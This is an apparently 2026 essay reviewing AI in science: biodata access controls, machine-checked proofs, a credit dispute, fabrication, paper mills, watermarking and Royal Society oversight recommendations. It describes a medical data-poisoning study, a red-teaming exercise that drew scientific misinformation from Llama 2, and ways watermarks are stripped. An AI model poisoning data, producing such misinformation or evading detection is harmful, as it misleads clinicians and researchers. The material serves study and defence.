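In February 2026 a group of researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed in *Science* that governments control access to the most hazardous biological data. Their scheme has several levels, like the biosafety levels of laboratories. The great majority of biological data would remain open, but a small amount of new data that could help a model make pathogens more dangerous would be available only to approved users in secure environments.

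The arguments for this scheme are that data are easier to control before publication than afterwards, and that experiments on dangerous pathogens are expensive and few institutions can do them. However, someone has to predict which data will prove hazardous, and a cautious official may restrict too much. Scientists in poorer countries, where outbreaks often begin, could lose access to data they helped to collect. Others prefer to control the point at which digital designs are turned into physical material. In 2024 many protein designers pledged to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening leaves the data open, but it works only if nearly all suppliers take part. The two measures can be used together, and a narrow restriction on new data would do little harm to open science.

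### A closed model and a proof anyone can check

It hardly matters whether a model is open when its results are proofs that a computer can check. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. An internal version of its model Claude, which outsiders cannot use, found the results. One paper describes a new attack on certain problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean, a computer language in which a small program verifies every logical step.

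Anyone can run that check without access to the model's weights or training data, and without trusting Anthropic. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and work out its practical consequences. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, did this in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that the attack does not break the current US standards.

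Most empirical science has no such check. A proof contains everything needed to establish its conclusion, but a paper reporting that a model detects cancer with 95% accuracy does not. Whether that claim is true depends on who the patients were, how doctors diagnosed them and whether test data leaked into the training data. Laboratories can test some of a closed model's predictions directly, for example by determining a protein's structure and comparing it with the predicted one. This takes far more time and money than running Lean, and a correct prediction for one protein does not guarantee a correct prediction for the next.

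Even in mathematics, readers cannot tell from a verified proof how the model reached it, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. They need this information to judge who deserves credit and what the model can do unaided, though not to judge whether the theorem is true.

### The dispute over the CRISPR-like enzyme

Another Anthropic announcement that autumn raised questions of credit and autonomy. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. The new system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combines an enzyme that writes DNA from RNA, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats.

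Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search, in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of this type, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that infected bacteria copy the repeats into short RNA molecules. Nobody knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes. The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic says Claude appears to have been the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein.

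Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026), Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. Recul reports that his private Claude account contained drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He does not allege that the company deliberately took his work, and says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks it more likely that people and earlier knowledge guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

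Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. It is also plausible that the agents found the repeats independently, because they searched a very large DNA database for unusual patterns and anyone could have found the repeats there. On the agents' autonomy, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that Anthropic's paper has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists.

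Outsiders can check whether the repeats exist, because the DNA sequences do not depend on Claude. To establish how Claude came to notice the repeats, they would need the agents' complete records, the model's training data and the logs of access to Mestre's account, all of which Anthropic controls. Mestre's evidence is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings. An independent examiner with confidential access to both sides' records could compare them without making either set of records public.

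Anthropic's laboratory raises the same problem of a company assessing its own safety. Anthropic says it works only at the two lowest biosafety levels and does not handle pathogens that can infect humans, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that the announcement describes no outside oversight.

Mestre has said he will stop using Claude, and other scientists may now hesitate to put unpublished work into a company's model. Posting a dated preprint first would give them proof of priority, but it would also show competitors what they had found.

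## Fabricated content and the proposals for oversight

Shared code and data help other researchers only if the data are real. The working group describes how people using AI can bring false material into science, by accident or on purpose.

### How false material gets in

A hallucination is a plausible but false output of a generative model, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. Hallucinations can occur without anyone intending to deceive, because an LLM builds text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and an invented reference can be just as likely as a real one.

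The working group's example is Galactica, which Meta trained on about 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific documents and opened to the public in November 2022. Users soon found that it produced confident-sounding nonsense and credited invented papers to real scientists, and Meta withdrew it after three days. Training a model mostly on good scientific sources therefore does not by itself prevent hallucination.

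Disinformation is false content that someone spreads on purpose, while misinformation can come from people who believe it. Researchers can also fabricate data, for instance by generating images of experiments they never ran.

Data poisoning affects the model itself, because an attacker plants false material where developers are likely to collect training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a training set with false medical claims. The resulting model gave more harmful answers but did as well as a clean model on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have detected the problem.

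Models can also inherit errors from earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each new model trains on the previous one's output, rare cases disappear first and the text eventually turns to gibberish. In medicine, these could be patients with unusual diseases. Other researchers found that models maintain their quality if developers keep the original human data and add the synthetic data to it. This supports the case for open repositories that clearly label which records are real.

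### The Llama 2 exercise

On 25 October 2023, the Royal Society and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, held a red teaming event. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures before others encounter them. According to the Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, 40 postgraduates in health and climate science tested Meta's LLM Llama 2, using tasks that scientists helped to design. Each student played two of four roles: a well-meaning person who spreads falsehoods by accident, a seller of unproven products, someone who enjoys causing disruption, and the operator of an organised campaign.

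The students submitted more than 260 responses in about two hours, most of which contained apparent misinformation. Llama 2 usually refused to repeat familiar falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change, but was much less reliable on specific scientific topics. One student received the claim that long COVID did not exist, and the model's output also cast doubt on the human role in rising carbon dioxide levels. Some responses included invented abstracts, and the scholarly tone made the errors harder for non-experts to notice.

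The 260 responses do not give a failure rate, because students were told to submit a conversation once it contained something false or misleading, and the Society did not publish how many attempts failed to produce such content. Its staff and Humane Intelligence graded the results quickly with a simple scheme. The students were volunteers from the London area with no training in how to test a model. No comparison group worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how much Llama 2 added to what a determined student could have written alone. Llama 2 is now several generations old, and its refusals are a poor guide to those of current models.

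The case for involving scientists is stronger, because they recognised errors that a general tester would probably have missed. Students also suspected that Llama 2 had learned from public relations material and pseudoscience because much good research is behind paywalls. If the students were right, open access to papers would make models more accurate. Nobody could check this, because Meta had released the model's weights but not its training data.

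### Paper mills and the technical remedies

Neither the integrity chapter nor the ethics chapter discusses paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers or places on their author lists. This is a serious gap. A paper mill's customers want a publication for their CV and may not care whether anyone believes it. A mill can also meet open science requirements and complete a reproducibility checklist by attaching a spreadsheet of invented data and working code.

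The technical remedies the working group offers are watermarking and records of origin. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours words from the "green" half. Ordinary text should contain about 50% green words. If a passage of n words contains g green ones, a detector calculates:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 130 of 200 words are green, z is about 4.2, a score that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 passages. Google DeepMind tested a related method, SynthID-Text, on about 20 million responses from its Gemini models and found that users noticed no loss of quality.

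Watermarks are less effective against someone who wants to conceal them. Heavy rewriting or translation can remove the signal, and short passages contain too little of it. The developer also has to add the watermark. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without one, so the openness that the working group recommends elsewhere makes watermarking less effective.

A record of origin is signed information, attached to a file, that shows which device or program made the file and how people edited it. A microscope could sign each image as it takes it, and a journal could then detect later changes. The signature would not show that the sample was the one described in the paper, but it would make fraud harder. Such a record is probably more useful to science than a text watermark, because false data do more damage than AI-generated text.

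Detectors of AI text need no cooperation from the AI's developer, but early ones were inaccurate. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text. A Stanford team found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector made very few mistakes on passages of medium length or longer.

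Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human-written papers would lead to about 400 false accusations if it checked 40,000 of them. Knowing whether AI wrote a paper also does little to establish whether its findings are genuine, because researchers may use AI to write up real results and fraudsters may write their papers themselves.

### What researchers have measured

Most estimates of AI use in research include papers with no fabricated content, such as one by an epidemiologist in São Paulo who asks an LLM to correct her English. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts and compared word frequencies in 2024 with those predicted from earlier years. "Delves", for example, appeared more than 25 times as often as expected. The paper concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5%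 of the 2024 abstracts. The true share was probably higher, because authors can delete the telltale words. The study did not assess whether the findings were sound.

Invented references are better evidence of carelessness. GPTZero, which sells detection software, checked all 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 of them, about 1%. These papers had passed peer review, and AI researchers should know what LLMs get wrong. A wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, as the conference's organisers replied, but an author who did not look up a source cannot have checked what it says.

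Organised fraud is growing much faster than science as a whole. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Richardson and colleagues (2025) collected papers that investigators had linked to paper mills and estimated that their number doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of papers doubles every 15. At those rates, suspected fakes would increase tenfold in five years and the whole literature by only about a quarter. They also found small groups of editors who handled a disproportionate share of the papers that journals later retracted. Paper mills were expanding before ChatGPT, so AI did not start this growth. Text detectors also will not stop editors who knowingly accept fakes.

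Open data can make poor papers easier to produce. Suchak and colleagues (2025) searched for formulaic studies based on NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024. Most linked a single factor to a complex disease, and many did not correct for the number of links their authors could have tested. The data were real and anyone could check the calculations. Suchak and colleagues suspected that AI and paper mills had contributed but could not prove it. They suggested that data providers track who uses open datasets and for what, which would make access slightly less open.

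Reviewers are also using AI. Pangram Labs, another detection company, examined about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. Pangram and GPTZero both benefit commercially from alarming results. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but accepting that a review is AI-generated requires trusting the detector. Noble accepts that journal peer review is broken in many disciplines because there are too many papers for the available reviewers, and sees a possible role for LLMs. But LLMs do not yet assess the trustworthiness of methods and code as well as people do. Noble also wants authors and readers to know when AI has been used in a review.

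### arXiv's limit on submissions

The server arXiv, a major success of open science, lets researchers post papers free of charge, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators give the papers a basic check. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reported that monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support requests.

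From 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. As 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, a rejected paper still counts towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to check their work first. Submissions in arXiv's main AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled. Moderators complained of thin papers and of "salami papers", which split one study into several.

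Submissions still rose in October, to about 42,000 according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate increased by only about 1%. One month is too short to tell whether the limit slowed growth. Co-authors can also get round the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to every author. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this.

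A paper mill with many customers could do the same, but a productive scientist working alone could not. The limit protects the moderators' time and was a reasonable emergency measure, but it does not distinguish false papers from good ones. Noble thinks the trend towards posting papers without peer review is making unreliable AI studies a worse problem. This is difficult for the Society because early posting is also part of open science.

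### Recommendation 4

The Society's main answer to these problems is Recommendation 4, on oversight by scientific communities. The Royal Society lists biased and poisoned data, scientific misinformation and the malicious reuse of models among the risks, and proposes four kinds of action:

- Funders and institutions would pay for the classifications of AI risk by field.
- Funders, institutions, companies and scientific communities would adopt existing ethical frameworks, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD, and combine open science with safeguards.
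- Funders, institutions and training centres would teach AI ethics and train scientists to anticipate risks, carry out red teaming and assess a model's ethical impact.
- The same three groups would support safety audits that involve scientists from outside AI and the communities a model affects.

Affected communities can notice things that engineers miss. Patients might point out that a dataset on their disease leaves out people who were too ill to travel to a research hospital. An ethical impact assessment is harder to specify, and the Society acknowledges that there are no standard methods for one.

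The recommendation's headline uses "should" for what communities ought to do, but the list beneath it gives actions that "can" be included. The equivalent lists in the other three recommendations use "may". The recommendation sets no deadlines or budget and names no body to check progress. Funders could enforce the proposals through grant conditions and universities through employment contracts, but a scientific community has no such power over its members.

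The list omits journals, although Recommendation 3 gives them several tasks and they are the main route by which fake papers enter the record. This is a strange omission for a Society that publishes journals. The soft wording is partly unavoidable, since a national academy cannot make law. But it sets no requirement that anyone could fail to meet, and in five years it will be difficult to say whether anyone acted.

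### Rules that funders and journals have adopted

Funders and publishers have been more specific about a narrower problem, the use of generative AI in writing and assessment. A policy published in September 2024 by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, lets applicants use generative AI with care but forbids assessors to use it to judge applications. The policy resolves the questions that Recommendation 4 leaves open, because it applies to identifiable people and UKRI decides who gets funding and who assesses applications.

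The European Commission first published guidelines for researchers on generative AI in March 2024, two months before the Society's report, and revised them in 2025. Under the guidelines, researchers remain responsible for their output, should disclose substantial use of generative AI, and should avoid substantial use of it in peer review. The guidelines are not binding, but universities and funders can write them into their own rules.

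Most large journals refuse to list an AI system as an author and require some disclosure, but their disclosure rules differ. *Science* has asked authors to declare AI assistance with writing, while Springer Nature has exempted copy editing. An author who used AI only for copy editing might therefore have to declare it to *Science* but not to Springer Nature. Oxford University Press also drew attention to unclear disclosure rules in a survey in September 2026.

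There is little evidence that disclosure rules work. In a 2025 study of 5,114 journals, He and Bu found that about 70% had an AI policy, but that AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast in those journals as in the rest. They also searched the full text of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI use. Some authors may not have known that they had to disclose it, and others probably feared that doing so would count against them. Journals could reduce that fear by asking every author the same short question and making clear that help with language is acceptable.

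The Royal Society's *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also sets out rules for the Society itself. The Society makes people responsible for its most critical scientific judgements, promises to be open about where it uses AI, and requires AI outputs to be "validated, reviewed and reproducible". This requirement is firmer than anything in Recommendation 4, but demanding reproducibility may be too strict, since the same LLM often gives different answers to the same question. The Society has promised a detailed internal policy, which will have to explain what "reproducible" means in such cases.

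### Not every lapse is misconduct

US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. An author whose LLM misspells a name in a real reference has made a small mistake. If a paper has 20 references, several of them invented, and the author never looked at any of them, that is arguably reckless. Generating data for patients who do not exist is fabrication, whatever tool the author used.

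Treating all three as misconduct would overwhelm investigators and encourage people to hide their use of AI. But excusing every mistake an LLM introduced would give fraudsters a defence, and a false claim can mislead a doctor whether or not the author meant it. Journals should correct the record in every case and leave questions of guilt to a separate investigation. This would fit the Society's 2021 warning that error and falsification are hard to tell apart.

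### Observation and human thinking

In the 2026 essay, Noble insists that AI-generated content "must not be confused with real-world observations". Noble cites five principles for using generative AI in science from a panel that the US National Academy of Sciences convened:

1. Disclose the use of AI and attribute contributions openly.
2. Verify AI-generated content and analyses.
3. Document AI-generated data.
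4. Attend to ethics and equity.
5. Keep monitoring and overseeing AI, and involve the public.

The third principle applies most directly to Noble's warning. If synthetic records carry a permanent label, another team will not mistake them for real patient records. It is less clear what to label when data are partly observed and partly generated. For example, some MRI scanners use AI to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements, so the image is partly a prediction. Researchers would need to keep the raw measurements as well as the image.

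Noble also argues that AI may help with doing science, but that "the thinking in science and AI needs to remain the responsibility of the human". In support, Noble cites a study by Michael Gerlich, who found that people who often use AI tools tend to score lower on critical thinking. This correlation does not show that AI caused the difference, since people who dislike analysing problems may use AI more. The better argument for leaving humans responsible for the thinking is that a scientist who cannot explain a result cannot defend or correct it.

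### "Mathematics in the Age of AI"

AI already does some of the thinking in mathematics, and the Society discussed the consequences at a meeting on 29 October 2026. The Oxford mathematician Ben Green organised it with Jonathan Keating. In Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Green saw the potential for a golden age but warned that "much of what we value is under threat".

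The Society published a summary, "Mathematics in the Age of AI", on 16 November. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog, describes it. More than 300 mathematicians and others discussed discovery, proof checking, the continuing importance of human understanding, and the effects on publishing, recognition and people early in their careers. The summary records a range of views, not agreed recommendations.

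The 2024 report mostly concerns whether others can trust and repeat a result. A computer-checked proof largely meets that standard, but it may teach mathematicians very little if nobody understands why it works. DeMillo goes further, arguing that enthusiasm for machine-checked proofs bypasses the human debate that makes mathematics reliable. This seems too pessimistic about machine-checked logic, although mathematicians still have to debate whether a theorem matters.

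A meeting at Harvard a week earlier had produced firmer proposals on credit and publishing. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives as the relative value of different kinds of work shifts, and that mathematicians get credit for contributing to large collaborations. It also recommends publication formats for databases, interactive work and explanations of known results. A hiring committee could then give a doctoral student credit for a year spent making an AI system's proof understandable to people.
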